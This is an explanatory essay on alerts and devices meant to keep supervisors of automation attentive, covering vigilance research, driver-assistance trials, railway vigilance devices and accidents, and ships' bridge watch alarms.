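# Devices and interfaces that draw an operator's attention back to an automated system

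## Why supervisors of automation lose attention, and what a device can check

People who supervise an automated system spend most of their time watching it work. They have to step in when it fails, but it seldom fails, so they find it hard to keep watching. Engineers have built many devices to draw their attention back, including the vigilance pedal in a train cab, the watch alarm on a ship's bridge, the attention reminder in a car, and the approval prompt that pauses an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) until a person approves its next step. The *operator* of any such system is the person responsible for supervising it and stepping in, and an *alert* is any light, sound, vibration or text used to direct the operator's attention.

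A driver on a highway near Boston switches on Pilot Assist in a 2017 Volvo S90. The car holds its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and it steers to stay in the middle of the lane. This is *partial driving automation*, Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, explains in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that Level 1 systems assist with one driving task and Level 2 systems with two. More importantly, the driver of a Level 2 car must supervise throughout, spot unexpected objects in the road, and notice when the steering goes wrong.

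If the driver's hands leave the wheel for long enough, a torque sensor in the steering detects the lack of force and the display shows "Apply Steering". The driver turns the wheel slightly and the message goes away. The sensor measures only force on the wheel, so it can't detect whether the driver has seen the brake lights ahead.

### The vigilance decrement

Research on this kind of watching began during the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

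The "Clock Test" that Mackworth published in 1948 was very dull. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes how participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

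Detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. The figures show a more moderate decline than Shalev's word "drastic" suggests. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on the demands facing tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. A historical review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces curves from three laboratories, where observers missed signals from the start and missed more as time went on. In one laboratory, detection fell from about 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent; in the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to slightly above 50.

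Other conditions in Mackworth's experiment are directly relevant to alerts. A break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Participants who had to wait for a telephone message did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the only message came, after an hour, and encouraged them to try harder. Warning participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a "danger zone", where they should expect more signals, had no effect. The 2025 review attributes the telephone result to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive did nothing by itself. But the call both interrupted and encouraged participants, so that experiment alone cannot show which one helped. A 1958 experiment by Jenkins, which the review also describes, gives better support for the effect of interruption, because a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline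 in performance.

Why do observers miss more? Psychologists have argued over this since the early 1960s, mostly in the terms of signal detection theory. The theory treats each moment of watching as a quantity of evidence that a signal is there. Evidence varies at random, around a higher average when there is a signal (μ₁) than when there is none (μ₀). The observer's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in units of their common standard deviation:

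d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

The observer also has a criterion, the amount of evidence needed before saying "signal". Detections can fall because d′ shrinks, so that skips and ordinary steps look more alike, or because the criterion rises and the observer lets doubtful cases pass. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many experiments only the criterion changed. Sensitivity seemed to fall only under very demanding conditions, such as faint signals, a fast stream of events or a load on memory. The 2025 review adds a simpler possibility, which Jerison and Pickett had raised in 1963, that the observer looks away, daydreams or dozes. The observer then makes fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, a pattern that is hard to distinguish in the analysis from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

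The dispute matters to anyone building a reminder, because an alert can plausibly regain the attention of an operator who has stopped watching. It is much less clear how an alert would help an operator who is watching the display but has become reluctant to call a doubtful blip a signal.

The timing of the decline varies by task. Across many later tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15, and in especially demanding tasks it appeared within the first few minutes. But when Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, they found little or no decline, although these observers missed many signals throughout. People also detect signals better when they are frequent and come at regular intervals, which puts supervisors of automation at a disadvantage. The laboratory curves come from tasks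 with about 30 signals an hour, while failures of a good automated system are far rarer and come at irregular intervals.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based an argument about design on this finding in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the rest, including checking that the automation works. But checking means waiting for unlikely events, which people do badly, so an alarm system with sound signals must do the monitoring. Bainbridge argues that if the equipment has behaved acceptably for a long time, the operator will not notice when the alarm system breaks down.

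The more serious irony, she argues, is that the plant's owners installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, yet they ask a person to check that it is working well. A computer may weigh more variables, faster and by more exact criteria, than anyone can follow in real time, so the operator can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgement of it can be.

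Bainbridge's paper is a short essay that draws on process plants and flight decks and contains no new experiment. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge overstates the evidence when she calls monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible" beyond about half an hour. The published curves show that observers still caught half to three-quarters of the signals. Her argument still holds, because no plant can rely on someone who catches only three faults in four, and the operator must still catch whatever the alarm system misses. Better automation makes this worse because operators meet fewer failures and so get less practice at handling them.

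### Drivers with Pilot Assist

A field trial with the Volvo described above shows how far this applies to ordinary drivers. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), a joint study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent two camera-equipped S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. After about 90 minutes of training, participants drove as they would in their own cars and used the automation when they liked. Analysts then coded the video for "visual-manual" activity (handling a phone, working the car's screen or controls, eating, grooming, reading, reaching for things) and for whether the driver had both hands off the wheel. The final data covered 138.8 hours on limited-access roads at more than 25 miles per hour.

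The researchers split the drivers into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial, without being asked to. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first update, which kept the automated steering active more continuously. Group C drove after the second, which strengthened the alert by adding an icon of two hands on a wheel to the text, changing the colour from amber to red, and replacing repeating tones with pulsing ones.

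The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on visual-manual activity.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

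According to the institute's news summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups did such side activities more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this was true only in the second half of the month. In the first two weeks, they did them less often with the system on than when driving manually, perhaps because they were new to it and cautious.

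The later rise in those groups is also based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7 percent is about nine minutes of activity in 36 minutes of use. Its odds of visual-manual activity were still significantly higher than in manual driving (odds ratio 3.32, 95% confidence interval 2.03 to 5.45), but group A's were not (1.21, 0.84 to 1.76). Group A is also not new evidence for the pattern, because an earlier paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, had already reported on a version of its data.

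Group C used Pilot Assist for nearly 26 hours in all and provides the better evidence that people do other things when the car steers. From the start, its drivers were busy with something else for about a third of that time, compared with less than a fifth of their manual driving. The difference was significant in the first two weeks but not in the last two. These results don't show that the stronger alert backfired, because the researchers recruited group C by a different rule, based on weekly highway mileage, and put more emphasis on the system's benefits when training it. All the drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, so they may have used it on easy stretches of road, where doing something else seemed safe. The trial supports the claim that drivers with partial automation turn to other activities, but there is less support for the claim that they do so more as they get used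 to it.

### Presence, response, looking and understanding

In Group B's last two weeks, the analysts never coded the drivers as having both hands off the wheel while Pilot Assist was on, yet the same drivers were eating, grooming or otherwise occupied for a quarter of that time. A device that checked only for a hand on the wheel would have given no alert.

Such a device checks whether the operator is present. It could also try to check whether the operator responds, looks, or understands, but an operator can pass any one of these tests and fail the next. A train driver who loses consciousness with a foot still on the pedal is present but will not respond, so railways also use devices that require a new action at intervals. A car driver who nudges the steering wheel to silence a reminder and keeps using a phone has responded without looking at the road. IIHS and MIT researchers saw similar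 behavior in a trial with Tesla cars.

Looking without understanding is harder to detect. Bainbridge notes that managers of a steady plant may require operators to write down instrument readings to make them pay attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Such a log shows only that the operator looked at the right dial at the right time.

An operator who correctly sees what is wrong may still fail to fix it. Bainbridge points out that manual skills decay without use, so an operator who takes over may set the process swinging around its target. Understanding also takes time to build. She notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

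Failing one of the simpler tests does not prove inattention, either. A driver with both hands in their lap may be watching the road closely, but the Volvo's sensor would still set off the alert. Force on a wheel, movement in a seat and gaze direction are all *proxies*, measurable signs that stand in for attention, and each can make an inattentive operator seem attentive or an attentive one seem inattentive.

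### From sensor to consequence

Most of these devices share a sequence of five parts. In the Volvo, *sensing* is the torque sensor's measurement of force on the steering wheel. *Inference* is the rule that too little force for too long means the driver has let go and may not be supervising. The *alert* is the icon, the text and the tones. The *response* is a turn of the wheel. The *consequence* is what the system does if the driver doesn't respond. Tesla's Autopilot, as of the 2020 Model 3, is a clearer example of this last part. After a series of stronger alerts, it slowed the car to a stop, switched itself off and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

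The weakest part of the Volvo's chain is the inference from force on the steering wheel to hands on the wheel, and from hands to attention. The sensor that triggered the alert also checks the response, so the driver can clear the message by applying force to the wheel. Every step can therefore work as designed without the driver's attention shifting. A *periodic response device*, such as those on trains, avoids most of this inference. It requires an action at set intervals, whatever the operator is doing, and intervenes if the operator doesn't respond.

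The "Apply Steering" message is an *attention reminder*, because signs of inattention in the driver trigger it. A *hazard alert* responds to a condition in the system or its surroundings, such as a pressure out of range or a car braking ahead. Bainbridge's alarm systems are hazard alerts. Hazard alerts can't cover every failure, because designers can only provide for faults that a sensor can detect, and automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Attention reminders are meant to keep the operator watching for the failures that only a person would catch.

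Another approach is to give operators enough to do that their attention does not lapse. Volvo's updates partly did this by letting drivers steer more themselves before the lane-centring dropped out. Reagan and colleagues suggest combining such cooperative steering with reminders based on monitoring both eyes and hands, though their trial did not test the combination. For process plants, Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She also considered the laboratory remedy of artificially increasing the number of signals, but advised against using simulated computer failures for this, because operators who meet them often will stop trusting the computer.

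## Dead man's switches and periodic checks on trains

A *dead man's switch* is a handle or pedal that the driver has to hold down while the train is moving. If the driver lets go, the brakes come on. The tram that overturned at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, in November 2016 had one built into its speed controller. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined the device and described how it worked in *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017). The driver had to press the controller down with a force of between 5.5 and 8.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 0.6 to 0.9 kilograms. If he released it, an alert sounded for four seconds, and the emergency brake came on unless he pressed down again.

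The switch responds only to downward force, which an unconscious driver can still supply. RAIB notes that the weight of an arm may be enough. At Waterfall in New South Wales in 2003, investigators believe that the driver had a heart attack and that the weight of his legs held the pedal in position. The train overturned on a curve and seven people died. After a 1983 derailment at Paddington in London, investigators found that an unconscious driver could keep the pedal pressed. A switch that needed more force would be harder to hold down by accident, but drivers must hold it for hours, and RAIB points out that greater force raises the risk of discomfort and strain injury.

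### How a periodic response device works

Railways added periodic response devices, usually called vigilance devices or alerters, to detect a slumped driver. A version common on German-influenced European railways combines a vigilance device with a dead man's switch. The driver holds a pedal or button down for up to 30 seconds and must then release it briefly.

The New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision, Beresfield NSW*, an inquiry into a 1997 accident, describes how the periodic check works on a coal locomotive. The timer starts when the driver releases the brakes. If 60 seconds pass without a reset, a light flashes on the driver's console. If nobody presses a reset button in the next 17 seconds, a bell also rings. After another 17 seconds without a reset, the device applies the air brakes on the locomotives and all the wagons. Braking hard enough also resets the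 timer, because it shows that someone is driving.

Many devices also accept other specified driving tasks as input, and the Australian Rail Track Corporation calls these systems "task linked". *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, a confidential safety report that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published in 2024, lists the tasks for one type of locomotive, including moving the power or brake controller, sounding the horn, and switching the headlights or wipers. A busy driver therefore sees few alerts. Alerts are more frequent on long runs across open country, where the driver seldom needs those controls.

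### Choosing the interval

The interval limits how far a train can run with nobody in control. Suppose the driver collapses just after a reset. The train then travels a distance D before the brakes come on:

D = v × (T + w)

Here v is the train's speed, T is the time from the reset to the first alert, and w is the time from the first alert to the brakes. At 100 km/h, a train covers 27.8 metres a second, or about 1.7 km in 60 seconds. The light and bell on the New South Wales locomotive add 34 seconds, so the train covers 2.6 km in total before braking begins.

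The table applies the same 34 seconds to shorter intervals, assuming that a driver who touches no other control responds to each light immediately.

| Interval before the light | Alerts per hour | Distance before the light, at 100 km/h | Distance before the brakes, at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 144 | 0.7 km | 1.6 km |
| 45 seconds | 80 | 1.3 km | 2.2 km |
| 60 seconds | 60 | 1.7 km | 2.6 km |

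Cutting the interval from 60 seconds to 25 produces 2.4 times as many alerts but shortens the distance before braking by only 37 percent, because the light and bell stages last as long as before. A designer could shorten those stages too, but this would cause more unwanted braking when an alert driver is slow to reach the button. British practice allows less time for the response, about five seconds after 60 seconds of inactivity (Mok, 2024, *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*). At 125 mph, a common top speed for British intercity trains, a train still travels 3.6 km before braking begins.

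Drivers and operators disagree about how long the interval between prompts should be. ATSB published a driver's complaint about a device that could require a response as often as every 25 seconds. Each time, drivers had to look away from the track to check that the flashing was the vigilance light and not one of the many messages on their displays. The driver argued that this made them more likely to miss a signal or a person on the line. The operator replied that it had chosen random intervals of up to 65 seconds because drivers answer a regular timer by muscle memory. An Australian standard gives 25 to 45 seconds as an example from existing freight locomotives, but only as guidance, and it obliges operators to meet the track manager's requirements.

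Neither side produced measurements, and the wider research is mixed. *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems*, by Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, cites some research suggesting that vigilance devices raise drivers' arousal and attention, and some suggesting that they divert attention from driving.

### The Beresfield collision

On the morning of 23 October 1997, a loaded coal train passed a yellow caution signal and then a red stop signal near Beresfield, north of Sydney. It ran into the back of another coal train standing on the same track. The driver, his assistant (called the observer) and a person on the station platform suffered serious injuries. The New South Wales Department of Transport inquiry took these times from the locomotive's data recorder:

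| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30:15 | Train passes the caution signal at 45 km/h |
| 06:30:54 | Someone presses a reset button |
| 06:31:20 | Someone presses a reset button again |
| 06:31:46 | Train passes the stop signal at 63 km/h |
| 06:32:02 | Emergency braking begins, 370 metres from the other train |
| 06:32:25 | Collision at 50 km/h |

In a case study of this type of device, *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) concluded that crews could operate it largely automatically, without conscious attention or vigilance.

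The times support them. The light flashes only after 60 seconds without a reset, and the two presses came 26 seconds apart, so whoever pressed the button at 06:31:20 was not answering an alert. The early press also delayed the next light until 06:32:20, five seconds before the collision.

However, Haworth and her colleagues overstate one detail in the case study when they write that the crew kept acknowledging the device until a collision was inevitable. At the last recorded press, the train was still about 1.1 km from the other one, and the inquiry put its stopping distance from 63 km/h at 579 metres. The crew had roughly another half minute to start braking.

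The inquiry found that the driver was unlikely to have been asleep, because he had waved back to another driver near Thornton shortly before the collision. It thought he was probably in what Canadian investigators call automatic behaviour syndrome, a state of fatigue in which people carry on with simple, familiar tasks but respond slowly to anything critical. Both men were on their second night shift in a row. A model based on their working hours gave them fatigue scores of 83 to 84, above the recommended maximum of 80 for work such as train driving.

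This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The score came from a roster, and nobody measured how alert the men were. Each man had a button, and the recorder did not show which of them had pressed his. If the observer was resetting the device, then the device was not checking the driver. The inquiry saw no good reason for the second button, since the observer could not drive the train from his seat.

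To find out whether drivers who respond to a device are actually alert, researchers need a separate measure of alertness. In a study designed in France, *Human operator efficiency in monotonous transport operations*, Coblentz, Cabon and Ignazi (1989) simulated a monotonous train-driving task with a dead man's pedal. They recorded brain activity by electroencephalogram (EEG) and measured the physical effort on the pedal.

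Watching drivers at work is another way to check a designer's assumptions. In *A methodology for the analysis of SPAD*, Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004) combined databases of trains that had passed signals at danger with field studies of how drivers used their equipment. They found that real procedures, and each component's role in them, were sometimes quite different from what the designers had supposed. There was a similar difference in how the reset buttons were used at Beresfield. The rules required the observer to operate the device "in conjunction with the driver", but the crew said they had no set procedure and that either of them might press a button.

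### The Sandilands derailment

The Croydon tram left its last stop before the accident at 06:05 on 9 November 2016, in darkness and heavy rain, with 69 passengers. It reached 80 km/h just before a group of three tunnels. Shortly after the last tunnel, the line curves sharply to the left and the speed limit drops to 20 km/h. The driver had taken that curve at least 693 times since the start of 2015. He usually began to brake inside the tunnels, about 16 seconds before the speed sign, but this time he did not. The tram entered the curve at 73 km/h, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) calculated that it would overturn at any speed above 49 km/h. Seven people died and 19 were seriously injured.

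Investigators tested the dead man's switch afterwards and found that it worked correctly, with no evidence that anyone had deliberately disabled it. The driver had evidently kept pressing the controller down the whole time. RAIB concluded that he had most likely lost awareness of driving for a while, during a stretch with almost nothing to do, and had possibly had a microsleep. RAIB defines a microsleep as an unintentional sleep lasting from a fraction of a second to a few minutes. Microsleeps often, but not always, involve closed eyes or a nodding head.

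A 60-second periodic response device would probably have missed this too. According to RAIB, the driver needed to do very little to control the tram's speed for about 49 seconds. If the timer had restarted when he last moved the controller, it would still have been running when the tram reached the curve. Microsleeps can also be much shorter. The trade magazine Rail Engineer describes a driver who briefly closed her eyes while bringing a train into London King's Cross. Nine seconds passed between her two uses of the brake, and the train hit the buffers at about 4 mph.

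A shorter interval might have triggered an alert in the Croydon tunnels, which might have woken the driver. But he seems to have regained awareness before the curve. About eight seconds before the tram reached the speed sign, he moved the controller into the brake position and straight back to drive within about a second. The tram was then 185 metres from the sign, and with good grip on the rails the emergency brake could have slowed it to 20 km/h in 84 to 90 metres. RAIB thinks he may have been confused about where he was and which way he was travelling. If so, he needed to know his position, which a vigilance light does not show. On a task-linked device, his brief movement of the controller would have reset the timer.

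### What railways have tried since

One response has been to make the check harder to pass by habit. After Beresfield, the New South Wales Department of Transport inquiry recommended that devices require specific responses at random. The random intervals in the Australian dispute follow only part of that advice, because the driver can't learn the timing but still performs the same action each time. In the US, *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared conventional alerters with more demanding "cognitive-based" ones in a pilot study with four students.

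The inquiry thought that making the driver acknowledge each caution or stop signal would be even more effective. Britain's Automatic Warning System already does something like this, with a horn that the driver must cancel. Rad and colleagues warn that drivers with low arousal may answer cab warnings automatically after losing track of the situation. They also cite a study in which more experienced drivers took considerably longer to respond to the British system, possibly because they knew they should check the signal first. A slow response may therefore come from an attentive driver, which makes response time hard to use as a measure of alertness.

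Another approach is to watch the driver directly. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, looked at the options between 2000 and 2002. In *Driver vigilance devices*, it judged three devices suitable for British conditions, out of 13 technologies by Mok's count.

After the Sandilands derailment, the Croydon tram operator installed a device that uses infrared light to track drivers' eyelid closure and head movement. When it detects fatigue or distraction, it sounds an alert and vibrates the driver's seat. Rail Engineer reports that the drivers' union called two strikes over the device, saying members had suffered headaches, dry eyes and blurred vision, but the strikes did not go ahead. The magazine also reports that the manufacturer's technology had independent safety certification.

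*High-tech data gathering to help tackle fatigue among train drivers* (Leach) describes later trials on main-line trains, which the RSSB is leading with some train operators. The equipment detects microsleeps and alerts the driver. It also records when microsleeps happen, and the industry hopes to use this data to change shifts and support individual drivers. Leach says it is "early days" and reports no results. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (Dunn, 2026) reports on a driver-monitoring project in the United States that ran from 2022 to 2024.

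These monitors could react much faster than a 60-second timer. Mok proposes a system that would cut the time taken to detect a sleeping driver from 65 seconds to two, but that figure comes from a design analysis, not a trial. RAIB's *Fatigue*, an earlier review of research and practice, warns that drivers may come to rely on a detector and be tempted to carry on when they are tired.

Railways can also make a train brake automatically when it is in danger, whatever state the driver is in. The Beresfield inquiry judged that a system to warn the crew about a missed signal would almost certainly have prevented the collision. In its Sandilands investigation, RAIB found that British tramways relied on the driver alone to control speed. Its chief inspector listed five areas for action, the first of which was technology that intervenes when a tram approaches a hazard too fast. *Literature Review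 on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021), written for the Canadian transport department, likewise argues that automatic braking should depend on the unsafe situation itself, not on the driver's failure to acknowledge a warning.

The amount of equipment needed is an obstacle to collision-prevention technology. Haworth and colleagues ruled it out as not feasible across the whole New South Wales network and recommended improving the vigilance device instead. They expected the improvements to reduce the chance of another collision like the one at Beresfield, but not to eliminate it.

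### The defence that these devices detect incapacity

Defenders of the dead man's switch can reply, largely correctly, that nobody built it to detect inattention. RAIB says the Croydon switch was intended to stop the tram if the driver became incapacitated, not to react to a driver who stopped being vigilant but kept pressing it. Mok concludes from the accident that the switch had "an inherent design defect", but it would be more accurate to say that it worked as designed and that the tramway had no safeguard against inattention.

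The argument that the device was meant only to guard against incapacity is weaker for the periodic device at Beresfield. The inquiry describes it as "an aid for monitoring driver alertness" as well as a defence against incapacity. The investigators found it effective only against a significant reduction in consciousness, so it could monitor alertness only crudely. A railway that fits a "vigilance control system" and then relies on tired crews to obey every signal can't fairly claim after an accident that the device had only the narrower purpose.

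These devices also don't always deal with incapacity in time. Dead man's switches failed to do so in the Waterfall accident. If both men at Beresfield had lost consciousness immediately after the last press, at 06:31:20, a perfectly working device would have applied the brakes 94 seconds later, about half a minute after the collision. A periodic response device can limit how far a runaway train travels, but it can't protect whatever lies within the next kilometre or two.

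Incapacity also seems to explain few of the cases in which trains pass signals at danger. Mok cites RSSB figures that attribute 49 percent of these cases to drivers' alertness and attention, and another 4 percent to drivers who were asleep or incapacitated. The second share may be smaller partly because the devices stop some trains with unconscious drivers before the trains reach a signal, but the figures don't show how often that happens.

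## Inferring attention from movement, touch and gaze

A reset button interrupts operators who are already paying attention, and a crew like the one at Beresfield can press it without taking in the signals. Designers of newer devices have tried to solve both problems by replacing the button with a sensor. The sensor detects something operators do anyway as they work, such as moving around, holding a steering wheel or looking at the road. The device alerts them only when the sensor stops detecting it, so in principle an attentive operator gets no alerts.

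The drawback is that the designer has to infer more about the operator's attention. People move in their sleep, and drivers can hold a wheel while reading a phone, so the usefulness of each signal depends on how often an inattentive operator still produces it.

### The watch alarm on a ship's bridge

On a small cargo ship at night, one officer often keeps watch alone while the autopilot steers. If the officer falls asleep, the ship holds its course even if something is in the way. The bridge navigational watch alarm is a timer intended to rouse the officer or alert someone else. The International Maritime Organization's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) set out its alarm sequence.

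The alarm stays silent for a dormant period, which the ship's master sets at 3 to 12 minutes. Then a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody resets the timer within 15 seconds, an alarm also sounds there. After another 15 seconds, a second alarm sounds where the master or the back-up officer is, loud enough to wake a sleeper. A third sounds 90 seconds later to alert other crew members. Cargo ships may sound the second alarm everywhere at once and leave out the third.

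The alarm can only call another person, whereas a locomotive's device applies the brakes. The distance formula for trains also applies here, with w as the 30 seconds between the first light and the alarm that calls the master. At 12 knots (about 22 km/h), a ship travels 1.3 km before the master's alarm sounds if the dormant period is 3 minutes, and 4.6 km if it is 12 minutes. The master must then wake up, reach the bridge and work out what is wrong.

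The officer can reset the timer with a button. Holding a reset device down does not postpone the alarm, so a slumped body can't keep the alarm from sounding, as it can with a train driver's pedal. The standard also accepts a signal from other bridge equipment if that equipment can register the officer's "physical activity and mental alertness". Some systems use a motion sensor, which restarts the dormant period whenever it detects movement. But a motion sensor registers only physical activity, so it can't distinguish an officer checking the radar from one shifting in a chair while asleep.

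### Dozing accidents in Japan

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *For Prevention of Accidents Caused by Dozing Watchkeepers* (2023) reviews 45 accidents in which the watchkeeper of a cargo ship or tanker dozed off. The board published its reports on these accidents between January 2018 and December 2022. Thirty-five of the ships ran aground, nine collided with another vessel and one struck a breakwater. Forty-three had only one person on watch, and 43 were on autopilot. Most of the accidents happened between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m.

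Forty of the ships had a watch alarm, and 34 had it switched on. On 33 of those 34, it did not sound. The board gives these likely reasons:

| Likely reason for the silence | Ships |
|---|---|
| The sensor picked up the sleeper's own movements | 16 |
| The accident happened before the set time ran out | 9 |
| Either of the two reasons above | 3 |
| Something covered the sensor | 2 |
| Faulty wiring | 2 |
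| Unknown | 1 |

One of the 16 was a 498-ton cargo ship that hit a much larger vessel at around ten in the morning. Its master was alone on the bridge, sitting in his chair with the autopilot on. He was worn out after a long period aboard, during which he had also done management work for the company that owned the ship. An officer on the other vessel saw the ship coming, sounded the whistle and called by radio. The master looked up when he heard the whistle and put the engines full astern, but it was too late.

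The manufacturer had recommended mounting the sensor so that the watchkeeper had to raise a hand to stop the alarm, a deliberate action much like pressing a button. On this ship the sensor pointed lower and probably picked up the movements of the sleeping man's body and legs. The board also thinks the master was less alert partly because he believed the alarm would wake him if he dozed.

The second accident the board describes in detail involved a small tanker whose alarm was set to seven minutes. Its master had been up since about 4:30 that morning and was leaning on the steering gear at around ten at night. He felt sleepy but expected to stay awake because he would soon have to turn the ship. He dozed off, and the ship missed the turn and hit a reef before the seven minutes were up. At 12 knots, a ship covers 2.6 km in that time. The alarm was reset to three minutes after the accident.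 Of the ships that may have had their accidents before the alarm was due to sound, four had alarms set to more than ten minutes.

A shorter dormant period would help in cases like the tanker's, but not on a ship whose sensor keeps restarting the timer. Fixing that means changing what counts as a reset, which brings back the interruptions the sensor was meant to remove.

Some crews bypass this alarm. *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), covers 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts that the branch completed after June 2009. In 20 of them, an officer had kept watch alone at night or in poor visibility, the watch alarm was disabled, or both. MAIB does not say how many of the 20 involved a disabled alarm.

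Among the contributory factors, MAIB lists crews who saw the alarm as a nuisance and older stand-alone systems that an officer must reset by hand. It contrasts these with systems that reset themselves when someone uses bridge equipment or sets off a motion sensor. The Japanese figures show the risk of relying on motion sensors. Officers are tempted to switch off an alarm they must press every few minutes, but if any movement resets it, they may leave it on and sleep through it. Resetting the alarm when someone uses equipment looks like a better compromise, since a sleeping officer is unlikely to operate the radar, although an officer properly watching through the window would still get alerts.

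Some officers leave the alarm off because they trust themselves. *Waking up to the BNWAS* (Pletschke, 2026) reports that the master of the Solong, which collided with the Stena Immaculate, testified in January 2026 that the alarm had been off. He sometimes switched it on when he was alone and sometimes did not, explaining, "I trusted myself".

### What accident files leave out

Accident investigators see only ships that had accidents, so 33 silent alarms out of 34 do not show that the watch alarm is useless. If an officer dozes off and the alarm wakes him in time to turn the ship, nobody investigates. Pletschke, a ship's master, writes that the alarm has "undoubtedly" woken officers on many occasions. She gives no count, but the claim is plausible, and the Japanese figures could not contradict it.

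A little algebra shows how weak the inference is. Take only dozes that would end in an accident if nothing woke the officer. Let q be the probability that the alarm sounds in time, and r the probability that the accident is then avoided. Among the accidents that still happen with the alarm switched on, the ratio of silent alarms to sounding ones is:

silent / sounding = (1 − q) / [q × (1 − r)]

In the Japanese files this ratio is 33 to 1. Very different alarms could produce it:

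| Alarm sounds in time (q) | Accident avoided when it sounds (r) | Share of accidents prevented (q × r) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 7% |
| 50% | 97% | 48% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 90% |

So the same files are compatible with an alarm that prevents 7 percent of these accidents and with one that prevents 90 percent. If an alarm always woke the officer when it sounded, the files would contain only accidents in which it did not sound, no matter how often it sounded when needed.

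Accident rates with the alarm on and off could also be compared, but the digest does not report how often officers on similar ships have the alarm on. Of the 40 ships with an alarm, 34 (85 percent) had it on, and on the other six it was not working or not switched on. If officers on similar ships have it on during 85 percent of comparable watches, the accident rate is the same with the alarm on or off. If they have it on during 95 percent of those watches, the rate is about 70 percent lower with the alarm on, and if they have it on during 70 percent, the rate is more than twice as high. Even with this figure, six ships are a very small sample, and officers who leave the alarm off may differ from the rest in how tired or careful they are.

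For better data, researchers would first need records of the hours that ships sail with the alarm on and off, split by time of day and by whether the officer is alone. Each alarm should also log every stage it reaches, so that researchers can count how often the master came in response to the second alarm and check what the ship was heading for. MAIB found that the ship's voyage data recorder did not always store the alarm's status, so auditors could not review how crews used the alarm. To estimate how often the alarm stays silent while an officer dozes, researchers would also need an independent measure of sleep on ordinary watches, such as video or EEG.

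The accident files are more useful for learning how the alarm fails than how often it wakes officers. On at least 16 ships, investigators thought a sleeping person had probably kept the alarm from sounding.

### Force and touch on the steering wheel

Carmakers have mostly used steering torque sensors, touch sensors and cameras. A torque sensor like the Volvo's can fail to detect relaxed hands, and a small tug can pass for supervision. An object attached to the wheel can also supply the force when no hands are on the wheel.

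Capacitive sensors in the steering wheel rim detect the touch of a hand by its effect on an electric field, so the driver does not have to pull on the wheel. They detect a hand's presence more directly than torque sensors do. *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, offers five points for robust detection of hands on the wheel and gives none to systems that rely on torque alone.

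Cold, dry, calloused or gloved fingers reduce conductivity, according to Euro NCAP's rules for touch-operated dashboard controls, and some of these conditions may well affect a touch sensor in the steering wheel rim. The larger limitation of touch sensing is that a driver can keep a hand on the wheel and look elsewhere, as Group B did in the Boston trial.

### Cameras that follow the head and eyes

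A driver-monitoring camera usually sits on the steering column, the dashboard or the mirror and films the driver's face. Software estimates which way the head is turned, where the eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids are open. Many of these cameras use infrared light, so they can film in a dark cabin.

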